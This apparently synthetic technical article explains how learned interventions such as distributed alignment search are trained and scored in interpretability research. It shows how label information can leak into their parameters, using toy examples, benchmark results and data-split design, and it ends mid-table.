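# Held-out counterfactual tests for leakage in learned interventions on neural networks

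## How a learned intervention works and how it is scored

A learned intervention is an edit to a neural network's internal state, and researchers fit the edit's parameters by training on examples. They use it in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained networks carry out. Researchers guess the algorithm, change the part of the network that should hold one of its variables, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. They rarely know in advance which part that is, so they search for it by training. In a held-out counterfactual test, they then freeze the trained edit and try it on inputs, or on whole tasks, that they kept out of the training.

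Such tests are worthwhile because training fits the edit to the predicted answers, so the edit may produce them for reasons that have little to do with the network.

### Setting a variable from another input

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them on. The activations at one place in the network form its internal state there, a vector h with d entries. In a language model, d is often in the thousands.

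The example throughout is a small task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the correct output is the truth value of (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), which is True if both pairs match or if neither does. For example, the output is True for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but False for (A, B, C, C). Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a small network to do this task perfectly and then studied how the network did it.

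The obvious algorithm computes whether x1 equals x2 (call this variable L) and whether x3 equals x4 (call it R), then compares L and R. Such an algorithm, written with named variables that a researcher can set by hand, is a high-level causal model. Another algorithm could store only the identity of x1 and do all the comparing in the last step. Both algorithms are right on every input, so a researcher cannot tell from the network's ordinary answers which one it uses.

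Setting a variable by hand can produce an output that neither of two inputs gives by itself. Suppose the algorithm runs on the base input (A, A, B, C), where L is true, R is false, and the output is False. The source input, which supplies a replacement value, is (D, E, F, F), where L is false, R is true, and the output is also False. If the algorithm runs on the base input but L is given its value from the source input, L becomes false, R stays false, and the output should become True. An edit that does nothing would miss this answer, and so would one that copies the source's output.

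The two algorithms predict different outputs when the source is (D, D, E, F) instead. If the stored variable is L, the swap changes nothing because L is true on both inputs, so the output should stay False. If the stored variable is the identity of x1, the swap turns the base into (D, A, B, C), where neither pair matches, so the output should be True.

The same operation on the network is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The researcher runs the network on the source input and records its internal state at some location. They then run it on the base input, replace part of the state at that location with the corresponding recorded values, and run the remaining layers. If the output matches the algorithm's prediction, that pair counts as evidence that the replaced part holds L.

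### Which part of the state to replace

If the researcher replaces the whole state, the later layers of a simple feed-forward network receive exactly what they would have received on the source input. Because the edit copies R as well as L, the network gives the source's output, False, instead of the True that the algorithm predicts.

Replacing single neurons may fail too. For example, a toy network could represent true as +1 and false as −1, but store L − R in one neuron and L + R in a second. The last layer outputs True when the second number is further from zero than the first. On the base input (A, A, B, C) the state is (2, 0), and on the source input (D, E, F, F) it is (−2, 0). Copying the first neuron from the source reproduces the source state, and copying the second changes nothing. Both give False, although replacing only L should give True. The network does store L, in the direction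 along which both neurons increase equally.

The subspace patch reaches it. Write h_b for the state on the base input and h_s for the state on the source input, and replace h_b by

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Here P is a d × k matrix with orthonormal columns, meaning that each column has length one and is perpendicular to the others. Multiplying the difference between the two states by Pᵀ gives the amount they differ along each of those k directions. Multiplying the result by P converts it into a change to the state. The part of the state perpendicular to all the columns keeps its base value.

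In the toy network, P has a single column, (1, 1)/√2. The difference h_s − h_b is (−4, 0). Multiplying it by PPᵀ gives (−2, −2), and the patched state is (0, −2). This is the state in which L and R are both false, and the output is True, as predicted.

For a single direction v, the formula reduces to h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use this form in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. *ReFT* (2024), a paper on adapting language models by editing their internal states, gives the general patch with R in place of Pᵀ. If P has as many columns as the state has entries, PPᵀ is the identity matrix, the two copies of h_b cancel, and only h_s remains. This case, called whole-state patching, involves no learning because every complete set of orthonormal columns gives the same result. It will be useful later for comparison with learned effects. The interpretability benchmark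 *MIB* (2025) includes it among its baselines as "Full Vector".

With fewer columns, the result of the swap depends on which directions P contains. Geiger and colleagues show this with a two-neuron network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs and whose weights rotate those inputs by 20 degrees. Swapping a neuron gives the wrong answer, but undoing the rotation before swapping a coordinate gives the right one. A researcher who tried only the neurons would wrongly conclude that the network does not represent its two inputs separately.

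An alignment map is an invertible function that re-expresses the internal state so that a variable gets its own coordinates. It is usually a rotation. The intervention rotates both states, copies the first k coordinates from source to base, and rotates the result back. The columns of P are the directions that the rotation turns into those k coordinates, so the two descriptions give the same edit. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) allows more flexible maps, defining an alignment map as any learned invertible function. The choice of family reflects an assumption about how networks store information.

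### Training the edit

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the 2023 paper, finds the rotation by gradient descent. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a high-level causal model, the variable to look for, a location in the network and a number of coordinates k. For hierarchical equality the variable might be L and the location the first hidden layer.
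2. Sample pairs of base and source inputs. Geiger and colleagues built 640,000 training examples and 19,200 test examples for each high-level model, with True and False equally common among the labels.
3. For each example, run the high-level model with the variable set from the source, and record its output. This predicted output becomes the training label. For the pair (A, A, B, C) and (D, E, F, F) it is True, whatever the network itself would do.
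4. Apply the patch to the network, compare its output with the label, and adjust the rotation to bring the two closer. The network's own weights stay frozen.
5. Measure how often the edited network gives the predicted output.

The comparison in step 4 uses cross-entropy. If p_i is the probability that the edited network assigns to the predicted output on pair i, the loss is

Loss = −Σ log p_i

summed over the training pairs. A pair on which the edited network gives the predicted output a probability of 0.2 adds 1.61 to the loss, and one at 0.9 adds only 0.11. Gradient descent turns the rotation, a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the total.

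A full rotation of a state with 512 entries is a 512 × 512 matrix, which has about 260,000 adjustable numbers. Researchers can instead learn only the k directions they need, and two directions take about a thousand numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama does sums, does this with a low-rank orthogonal matrix. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, instead trained a full rotation with 16.8 million parameters on Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, and learned the number of coordinates along with it.

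On hierarchical equality, when DAS searched for L and R together in the first hidden layer, the edited network gave the predicted output on up to 100% of pairs. A search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. DAS reached 99% when it searched for L alone, but stayed close to 50% in the same layer for the rival hypothesis that the network stores the identity of x1. Scores for L and R together fell to between 51% and 67% in the second layer and about 50% in the third, which would make sense if the network had merged the two relations by then.

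### Interchange intervention accuracy

These percentages are interchange intervention accuracies. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs on which the edited network gives the output that the high-level causal model predicts. For N pairs,

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[network output after the patch = predicted output]

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not. The toy network makes it easy to compute. The table below tries four edits on four pairs, always with L as the variable to set. The last two columns patch along a single direction, with angles counted from the axis of the first neuron. The direction that really carries L lies at 45 degrees.

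| Base | Source | Predicted output | No edit | Whole-state patch | Direction at 80° | Direction at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A, B, C) | (D, E, F, F) | True | False | False | False | True |
| (A, A, B, B) | (C, D, E, E) | False | True | False | False | False |
| (A, A, B, C) | (D, D, E, E) | False | False | True | False | False |
| (A, B, C, D) | (E, F, G, H) | True | True | True | True | True |
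| IIA | | | 2/4 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% | 3/4 = 75% | 4/4 = 100% |

The direction at 80 degrees depends almost entirely on the second neuron, but it still gets three of the four pairs right. It fails only on the first pair, and without that pair it would have scored 100%, the same as the correct direction.

Without any edit, the network gives the predicted output whenever base and source agree about L, because the swap then has nothing to change. In the table they agree half the time. If all four objects were instead drawn at random from the 26 letters of the alphabet, two letters would seldom match, so L would nearly always be false on both inputs, and the unedited network would score about 93%. An intervention that scored 90% on those inputs would do worse than no intervention.

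The chance level of IIA depends on the hypothesis and on how the researcher samples the pairs, and above all on how often the swap should change the answer. For example, Wu and colleagues asked the language model Alpaca to say yes only if a price lay between two given bounds, and tested four hypotheses about how it decided. To measure the chance level for each, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one. IIA was then about 0.50 for the two hypotheses built on checks against the bounds. It was about 0.60 for the other two, in which the model represents the midpoint of the bounds or the whole interval as one variable, because of how often the intervention flips the original answer under those hypotheses.

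The best score for the interval hypothesis was 0.72, which is respectable compared with 0.50 but much less so compared with 0.60. The two boundary hypotheses reached 0.90 and 0.86. For the second of these, the learned rotation at one central location scored 0.83, while a random rotation there scored 0.53. Alpaca answered only 85% of the ordinary questions correctly, which sets a rough ceiling on the scores, because an edited network is unlikely to follow an ideal algorithm much more faithfully than the unedited one does. *MIB* addresses this by excluding every example on which the model gets the base or the source input wrong.

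*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines IIA as an expected value over a probability distribution of interventions, so the score depends on how interventions are sampled. A hand-built network that handles only three shapes has 81 possible inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source, so one can test every pair. For most networks, one has to sample the pairs, and the sampling rule becomes part of the claim. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives the example of a test that swaps each variable with a fixed probability. A high score at a probability of 0.1 means that the explanation holds under mild edits, whereas at 0.5 it has to hold under much more severe ones. Two papers can therefore report the same IIA and have shown quite different things.

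Choosing the sample well and knowing the chance level do not solve the problem raised at the start of this section. The high-level model supplies the answers in step 3, and training fits the rotation to them in step 4. Even the IIA figures in the main results table for hierarchical equality come from the training pairs, though Geiger and colleagues also tracked accuracy on unseen pairs. A score near 100% may mean that the network keeps L in its own subspace and DAS found it, or that the rotation learned enough about the answers to produce them itself. With a flexible enough alignment map, the latter can happen even in a network with random weights, for which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports over 80% on this same task. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

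## How answers get into the parameters of an intervention

Every trained intervention uses labels, which is harmless in itself. In the toy network above, L lay along the direction at 45 degrees before any training, so labels would only have guided the search towards it. Leakage is information about the correct answers that enters an intervention's parameters during training and raises the score without reflecting the network's own computation. An intervention leaks if its parameters depend on the labels and the edited network gives the predicted answers even though the replaced part of the state does not hold the variable in a form that the later layers use. Whole-state patching cannot leak because it has no parameters.

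Leakage can take three forms. The simplest is memorisation, in which training finds parameter values that happen to give the right answers on the training pairs, much as a curve with enough bends can pass through any set of points. The score then falls to chance on new pairs.

A flexible alignment map can also itself compute the variable. Suppose a layer holds the four objects of the equality task, but the network never compares x1 with x2. A map that takes in the whole state can make the comparison and store the result in a separate coordinate, and swapping that coordinate then has the predicted effect. The score stays high on new pairs because the map's comparison is correct for them too.

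The last form is a false link between an input property and an output. A network may represent the property along one direction while a different direction, unaffected by the property, controls the output. A learned direction between the two can respond to the property and change the output accordingly. A later section covers such directions, called parasite features.

Testing on new pairs made from the same names and templates reveals memorisation, but not a map that computes the variable or a false link, because both also work on new pairs of this kind.

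### The effect of a single direction

The subspace patch with one direction d, a vector of length one, adds (d·Δ)d to the base state, where Δ = h_s − h_b is the difference between the source and base states. Let z be the network's score for True minus its score for False, and let g be the gradient of z, which gives the rate at which z rises with each entry of the state. If the step is small enough for z to behave like a straight line, the patch changes z by

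(g·d)(d·Δ)

This is the first-order effect. The factor d·Δ measures how far the two inputs differ along d, and g·d measures how strongly the output responds to a change along d. Both factors must be nonzero for a direction to have an effect, but different components of d can make them nonzero.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a minimal example of a false link, using a state with two dimensions. Changing the input moves the state only along the first axis, so Δ = (1, 0), and the output responds only to the second axis, so g = (0, 1). Copying the whole state therefore has the effect g·Δ = 0, which means the network does not use this difference. But patching only along the direction halfway between the axes, d = (1, 1)/√2, has an effect of 0.5, because d·Δ and g·d are both about 0.71. This patch moves the state by (0.5, 0.5), which includes a step along the second axis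 that neither input produces.

Gradient descent tends to find such directions because cross-entropy keeps rewarding a larger push towards the labelled answer. For a single pair, the largest first-order effect that any direction can have is

½(g·Δ + |g||Δ|)

and the direction that reaches it lies halfway between g and Δ. The whole state has the effect g·Δ, which is smaller unless g and Δ point the same way. So the labels pull d away from the variable even when the network really uses the variable. If g is (1, 1) in the example above, the direction of the variable has an effect of 1, the same as the whole state, but the halfway direction has an effect of 1.21.

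In real models, training can greatly inflate an intervention's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, at the last internal state before the output. Copying that whole state has exactly the same effect on the answer as replacing the review. On test pairs, copying only the direction DAS had learned moved the answer 2.98 times as far. When they replaced cross-entropy with a squared error that is smallest when the intervention matches the effect of replacing the whole input, DAS came close to that effect across fourteen models. The network and the data were the same under both losses, so most of the excess must have come from the training objective.

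In earlier layers of six small models, whole-state patching had no clear effect at 4,630 places, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. DAS had a clear effect at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, with a median of about 4% of the effect of replacing the input, but memorisation cannot explain them because they appeared on test pairs.

Whole-state patching is a fair comparison here because the intended answer is the source input's own answer. In the equality task, the intended answer often differs from the source's. Copying the toy network's whole state transferred R along with L, so patching only part of the state legitimately did better there.

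### Any answers on a small training set

The same formula shows how a direction d can memorise the training answers. Suppose that z is the score for True minus the score for False, so a positive effect pushes towards True and a negative one towards False. Suppose also that the gradient g is about the same for every pair. If the training differences are linearly independent and there are fewer of them than dimensions, one can nearly always choose d to give any pattern of signs on the training pairs.

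Suppose a state has D entries, and n training pairs have linearly independent differences Δ₁, …, Δₙ, where n is less than D. Let σᵢ be +1 if pair i is labeled True and −1 if it is labeled False.

1. The conditions u·Δᵢ = σᵢ are n independent linear equations in D unknowns, so some vector u satisfies them all.
2. Let q be the part of g that is perpendicular to all the training differences. Adding a multiple of q to u does not disturb the equations.
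3. For the sum u + tq, the response of the output is g·u + t|q|². This is positive if t is large enough.
4. Divide u + tq by its length to get d. The effect on pair i is now a positive number times σᵢ.

The argument fails only if q is zero, which happens when g is a linear combination of the training differences. If each pair has its own gradient, one can require both d·Δᵢ = σᵢ and d·gᵢ = 1 before rescaling. This doubles the number of equations, so the guarantee holds for up to D/2 pairs, as long as all the differences and gradients are linearly independent.

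An example in three dimensions has g = (0, 0, 1) and two training pairs with differences (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Neither difference affects the output, and whole-state patching has no effect on any pair in the table. Yet for every possible labelling of the training pairs, there is a direction that fits it. The last column shows the effect of each direction on a new pair with difference (0, 1, 0).

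| Labels of the two training pairs | Direction d | Effect on pair 1 | Effect on pair 2 | Effect on the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | (1, 0, 1)/√2 | +1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |
| True, False | (1, −2, 1)/√6 | +1/6 | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| False, True | (−1, 2, 1)/√6 | −1/6 | +1/6 | +1/3 |
| False, False | (−1, 0, 1)/√2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

The effect on the new pair follows from the training labels and does not depend on that pair's own answer, so memorisation can be detected on new pairs.

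Even with the right sign, an effect of +1/6 may be too small to change the answer if the network scores False far above True on the base input. The argument therefore shows how much freedom a direction has on a small training set, but it doesn't show that DAS will reach 100% accuracy on random labels.

For a subspace with k directions, a similar measure of freedom is the number of parameters that can vary independently. The matrix P has Dk entries. Requiring its columns to have length one and to be perpendicular to each other removes k(k + 1)/2 of them. Turning the columns within the subspace does not change the patch, which removes another k(k − 1)/2. That leaves

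k(D − k)

free parameters.

The number of free parameters relative to the amount of training data varies greatly between experiments. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) trained single directions on 400 examples per task in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The 400 examples came from 200 pairs, each used a second time with base and source exchanged. An exchanged pair has the difference −Δ and the opposite label, so it adds no independent constraint. In the 70-million-parameter model, the state has 512 entries, so a direction has 511 free parameters and at most 200 independent differences to fit. It can therefore fit any labels to first order. In the 14-million-parameter model, the state has only 128 entries, so such a fit is no longer guaranteed.

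An intervention can have enough parameters to memorise answers without doing so during training. Arora and colleagues ran DAS for only 100 update steps and scored it on 100 examples that shared no sentence with the training set. Memorising training sentences would not explain a high score on those examples.

At the other extreme, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* uses 1,280,000 training examples for an equality network whose layers have 16 neurons. In such a layer, a subspace of eight directions has 64 free parameters, so a rotation has almost no chance to memorise the examples. The paper mainly concerns maps far more flexible than rotations.

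### A perfect map for any algorithm

Theorem 1 of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* states that if an alignment map can be any invertible function, and the network and algorithm meet five assumptions, then some map makes every interchange intervention give the output that the algorithm predicts. IIA is then 100%, whichever algorithm for the task the researcher picked.

1. One could list the possible inputs one after another. This is true of texts and of digital images.
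2. No two inputs lead to the same internal state in any layer.
3. In every layer, there is for each possible answer some internal state from which the network gives that answer as the clear winner.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, and to leave at least one neuron unused in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

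The second assumption matters most for leakage because it means the state still contains all the information in the input. It seems to hold often. The paper proves that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) almost surely satisfy it when their weights are random. The equality network also gave a different state for each of 1,280,000 sampled inputs, in ten repetitions.

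The proof assigns a serial number to each state that the network reaches on some input, and the map encodes a version of that number in every new coordinate. Any one coordinate is then enough to identify the input. This is possible because the reachable states are countable and the real numbers are not. The coordinate for L now determines L trivially, since the input determines whether x1 equals x2.

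Suppose the intervention swaps that coordinate, with base input (A, A, B, C) and source input (D, E, F, F). The coordinate for L then holds the source's serial number, while an unused coordinate still holds the base's. Together they identify both inputs and so determine the algorithm's answer, which is True. The map must then turn this combination back into an internal state of the network. No ordinary input produces the combination, so the proof can map it to a state from which the later layers output True. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Slightly different states give the same answer, so there are enough for every combination to have its own.

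The construction works whether or not the network ever compares x1 with x2. One could do the same for the identity of x1, or for an implausible variable.

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it, that a map of reasonable size can express it, or that a map learned from some inputs would work on others. The paper describes the construction as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not apply if the researcher allows only rotations, because rotations cannot assign serial numbers freely.

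One of the paper's experiments shows how far a learned map can get towards such an answer key. It trained a flexible map to align the equality network with the algorithm that stores the identity of x1. With 1,000 training examples, the map reached an IIA of over 99% on those examples. With 1,280,000, it never got above 55%, even on the training set. The network's states still contained the information about x1, but states for inputs with the same L and R were very close together. In the third layer, the closest pair of states that shared both values was 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest pair that did not. The map could memorise 1,000 answers, but it was probably too small to separate so many near-identical states in the larger set.

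### Maps that succeed in untrained networks

If theorems of this kind were the only evidence, one could dismiss the problem as a curiosity about infinite lookup tables. The experiments in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* are harder to dismiss, because they score trained maps on test pairs. They compare three kinds of map:

- The identity map leaves the state as it is, and the search picks individual neurons to swap.
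- The linear map is a learned orthogonal matrix, as in ordinary DAS.
- The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, or RevNet, a small neural network whose design guarantees that one can undo it exactly. More layers or more neurons make it more flexible.

On the trained equality network, linear maps reproduced the drop in IIA in the deeper layers that Geiger and colleagues had found. With the non-linear map, a RevNet, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The apparent location of the variable L therefore depends on the choice of map. A researcher who used the rotation would conclude that L is easy to find in early layers and hard to find in later ones, while one who used the RevNet would see no difference between layers.

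The equality network with random weights is the more informative case, because it has not learned to compare anything. The IIA of over 80% noted earlier was the best of five runs with the most flexible RevNet, which swapped eight coordinates for each variable in the first layer. Each equality held in half of the sampled inputs, so guessing would score about 50%. As the network trained, simpler maps reached similar accuracy.

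Memorisation is a poor explanation for this result, given 1,280,000 training examples and a separate test set of 10,000. More likely, the random layer preserved the four objects and the map learned to compare them. The paper does not establish why its maps generalise as well as they do. Theorem 1 does not cover this result, because its fifth assumption requires a network that solves the task.

The paper's other main experiment uses language models and the indirect object identification task, in which a text names two people and the model must say which one receives something from the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm under test has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm answers with the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA.

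The authors tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and edited the middle layer. Only the two larger models learn the task. With a RevNet as the alignment map, all four reached perfect IIA while their weights were still random. The RevNet also aligned the fully trained 31M and 70M models with the algorithm, even though they cannot do the task, but less accurately than before training. The authors suspect that these small models' states become squeezed into a few directions late in training, which would make the information harder to extract.

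The 410M model starts to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect IIA at every step tested, from random weights onward, so its score did not show when the model acquired the ability. A four-layer RevNet did almost as well but dipped at step 1,000. With linear maps, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

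This favors linear maps but doesn't show that they are free of leakage. Their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the ordinary task, and the paper suggests that linear maps may also partly learn the task. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, the effect of a direction exceeded the whole-state effect, which shows the same thing with far fewer parameters.

All of these scores come from new test pairs made by the same generator as the training pairs, and for the language models the generator used the same pool of names. The map failed when it was tested on disjoint sets of names, as the next section describes. The scores therefore show that in-distribution accuracy can be perfect in a network that has learned nothing, but they do not show that the maps would pass a stricter test.

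### Arbitrary answers as a control

Another way to estimate leakage is to train the same method on answers that the network has no reason to give. The idea comes from work on probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a property in a network's internal states. A probe can succeed because the states contain the property or because the probe itself learned the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore proposed control tasks, whose arbitrary labels a probe has to memorise, and compared a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on the control task.

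Wu and colleagues found that a variant of DAS has a substantial effect even in networks with random weights, or when the answers are irrelevant words. In 2024, Arora and colleagues then applied control tasks to learned interventions in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 tasks on English grammar, such as continuing "John walked because" with "he" and "Jane walked because" with "she". An intervention should make the model continue the base sentence as it would continue the source sentence. The score is the logarithm of the factor by which the intervention raises the odds of the source's answer over the base's answer, so 0 means no effect. For each method, the benchmark takes the best score across positions in the sentence at each layer, then averages over the layers.

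In the control version, "dog" replaces "he" and "give" replaces "she". Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. The sentences keep their division into two classes, so a method only has to connect a distinction that the network may well represent, such as gender, to two unrelated words. It does not have to memorise a label for every input, as a probe does in its control task. The control thus mostly measures how easily a method makes false links.

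DAS made them easily. The table gives averages over all 29 tasks for four of the nine model sizes, with a linear probe for comparison.

| Pythia model | DAS score | DAS selectivity | Probe score | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 | 4.20 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.34 | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 |

DAS has by far the highest raw score at every model size. Subtracting the control removes more than half of that score in the smallest model and three quarters in the largest, and from 160M upwards DAS is less selective than the probe. The probe's selectivity is slightly higher than its raw score, which can happen when the intervention pushes the arbitrary words the wrong way. DAS has access to the model's outputs during training, while the probe only has to tell the two classes of sentence apart. The authors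 concluded that much of the advantage of DAS comes from this access.

These figures need a correction. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the code released with *CausalGym* passes the token positions of the base and source sentences to the intervention in swapped order. The swap makes no difference in ten of the tasks, because both sentences have the same number of tokens up to the place of the edit. In the other 19, the code picks a wrong token in 12% to 100% of the training pairs.

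They re-ran the 19 tasks with the positions in the right order, on the five models up to 410M. The probe's score rose to 96–100% of the score of whole-state patching, depending on the model. A simpler method, whose direction is the difference between the two classes' average states, rose from 58–78% to 96–98%. DAS, after retraining, scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as much as whole-state patching and still beat every other method on all 19 tasks. So the benchmark correctly ranked DAS first but underrated the methods that do not train on the output.

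The selectivities in the table come from the faulty code, so their averages are uncertain. But in the 31M model, DAS also loses its lead on the ten tasks that the fault did not affect, so the fault cannot be the reason there. The published results for these tasks average 5.26 for DAS and 1.83 for the probe, while the selectivities average 1.58 for DAS and 1.70 for the probe.

Selectivity is still a rough measure, because training on the control task produces a different direction from training on the real task. A high control score shows what the method can do, but not what it did with the real labels. For example, DAS may be able to connect gender to "dog" and still find the direction the network uses for "he" and "she".

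A positive selectivity doesn't prove that a direction is sound either. In one of the unaffected tasks, the model should continue a sentence with "ever" if its subject begins with "No" and with "never" if it begins with "The". The 14M model gets this right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Whole-state patching scores 0.10, so it barely changes the odds, while DAS scores 5.50, which multiplies them by about 245. After subtracting the control, DAS still has a selectivity of 1.13, against 0.12 for whole-state patching. Perhaps "ever" and "never" are easier to produce in that position than the control's arbitrary answers, "dog" and "give". The control would then subtract too little, and some of the leakage would remain in the score.

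## How data splits hide or expose leakage

Researchers usually guard against memorisation by testing on examples outside the training set. For an interchange intervention, however, each example is a pair of inputs, so a researcher can keep every test pair out of training and still train on nearly every test input.

### Splitting pairs and splitting inputs

With 100 inputs, each can be the base with any of the other 99 as the source, which gives 9,900 ordered pairs. Suppose the researcher picks 80% of these pairs at random for training. Each input belongs to 198 pairs, 99 as the base and 99 as the source, so it stays out of training only if all 198 are in the test set, which has a chance of less than one in 10^138. The test pairs are therefore new combinations of inputs already used in training.

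To test on new inputs, the researcher has to set inputs aside before forming any pairs. Setting aside 20 of the 100 gives these groups:

| Base input | Source input | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| seen | seen | 80 × 79 = 6,320 |
| seen | unseen | 80 × 20 = 1,600 |
| unseen | seen | 20 × 80 = 1,600 |
| unseen | unseen | 20 × 19 = 380 |

Both members are familiar in 6,320 pairs, one is new in 3,200, and both are new in 380. All training pairs must come from the 6,320 familiar pairs. Some of those are also worth holding out, as a comparison test on familiar inputs.

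The distinction matters because a direction can memorise individual inputs. The first-order effect of patching along a direction d is (g·d)(d·Δ), and since Δ = h_s − h_b, d·Δ = d·h_s − d·h_b. The direction therefore assigns each input a single number, and the effect on a pair depends on the difference between its two inputs' numbers.

Now suppose the researcher tosses a coin for each input and treats the result as the variable. If the state has many more than 80 entries, there will nearly always be a direction that gives the same positive number to every "heads" input, the corresponding negative number to every "tails" input, and still moves the output. Patching along this direction pushes the output the right way when the two inputs' tosses differ and does nothing when they match. This works on all 6,320 pairs, including any the researcher held back, even though the variable is meaningless,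 because the pairs impose only about 80 constraints. On the 380 pairs of unseen inputs, the same direction does no better than chance.

A high score on held-out pairs of familiar inputs therefore rules out only memorisation of particular combinations. A split where only the source is new tests whether the edit picks up the right value from an unfamiliar input, and one where only the base is new tests whether a familiar value still has the right effect in an unfamiliar state. Comparing the two scores can help locate a failure.

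Testing on pairs with one familiar member can be misleading, though, if all the pairs differ in the variable, as in *CausalGym*. The value of the new member can then be inferred from the familiar one. For example, suppose the coin-toss direction assigns +1 to a familiar source that came up heads. The base must then be tails. The direction assigns the base a number unrelated to its coin, but the effect has the right sign as long as that number is below +1. Only pairs in which both inputs are new rule out any help from memory of individual inputs.

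### The same problem in biology

Computational biologists encountered this problem earlier when predicting which proteins bind to each other. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, sorted test pairs by whether both proteins, only one, or neither had appeared in training. Performance differed significantly between the three classes for all seven prediction methods they tested on yeast and human proteins.

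Random splits had hidden these differences. In Park and Marcotte's randomly split test sets, more than 99% of pairs contained two proteins that also appeared in the training data. They found that, of all 240,802,485 possible pairs of human proteins, only 19.2% had both proteins in a database of well-supported interactions, while 49.2% had one and 31.6% had neither.

The drop can be large. *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* reports results for a later method on the same yeast data. The score is the probability that the method ranks a binding pair above a non-binding one, so guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.82 with random splits and also when both proteins had appeared in training, but 0.62 when one protein was new and 0.61 when both were.

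Park and Marcotte attribute the differences partly to proteins that appear unequally often in the binding and non-binding training pairs. A method can then learn which proteins tend to bind without learning anything about the pair. Similarly, if a source input in an interchange intervention mostly comes with the label True, the edit could learn to push towards True whenever that source appears. Balancing the labels for each input, as well as over the whole training set, removes this shortcut.

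Park and Marcotte recommend reporting a separate score for each class, and four scores when the two members of a pair play different roles, as a protein and a drug do. Base and source inputs also play different roles, so each of the four rows in the table above should have its own score. They accept random splits from researchers who are interested only in pairs of familiar members and say so. That exception seldom applies to interpretability, where the claim is usually about how a network performs a task, not about 80 particular inputs.

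### Familiar names in new sentences

In its main experiments on indirect object identification, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* kept any sentence from appearing in both the training and the test set. The two sets could still share names, so a test sentence could be new even if every name in it had appeared in training. In an appendix, the authors repeated the experiment with entirely different names for training and evaluation. They edited layer 12 of the 410M Pythia model and tested the same ABAB-or-ABBA algorithm.

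| Network and alignment map | IIA with shared names | IIA with different names |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, RevNet | perfect | low, no alignment found |
| Fully trained, RevNet | perfect | perfect |
| Fully trained, linear map | close to perfect | reasonably high |

The trained network and the one with random weights gave different results only on the new names. This is probably because the map for the random network learned how to handle particular names, while the trained network represents the order of the names regardless of which names they are. According to the paper's main discussion, the map fails to generalise to new names, but the appendix shows that this happened only in the random network.

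This is a single comparison, at one layer of one model, and low test scores can also come from a poorly trained map. These maps were hard to train, and IIA often stayed low for thousands of steps before jumping. In a check on five separately trained versions of the model, with shared names, the authors could not align one version that did perform the task, and they suspect they had trained its map poorly. Reporting the training score beside the test score would help separate a map that fails on new names from one that never learned the training names.

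Testing on new names also does not expose a map that computes the variable by itself. The RevNet that succeeded on the random equality network did so even though practically every test object was new, since each object there is a list of four random numbers. The map can apparently learn a general way to compare two lists of numbers, but in this experiment it did not learn one for comparing names in a random language model.

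### Splitting by entity and by context

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark that separates new names from new wording. It covers facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For example, an edit might replace the continent of Paris with that of Tokyo, after which the model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia". The benchmark provides two splits:

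- The entity split divides the cities or other entities at random, with 50% for training, 25% for development and 25% for testing. All three parts use the same sentence templates.
- The context split divides the templates in the same proportions and uses the same entities throughout.

The table shows some of their results for Llama2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The score averages how often the chosen attribute changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same. The multi-task versions are also trained to keep the other attributes the same.

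| Method | New entities | New templates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 40.5 | 39.5 | −1.0 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 | −2.4 |
| Selected neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 | +0.2 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | +0.8 |
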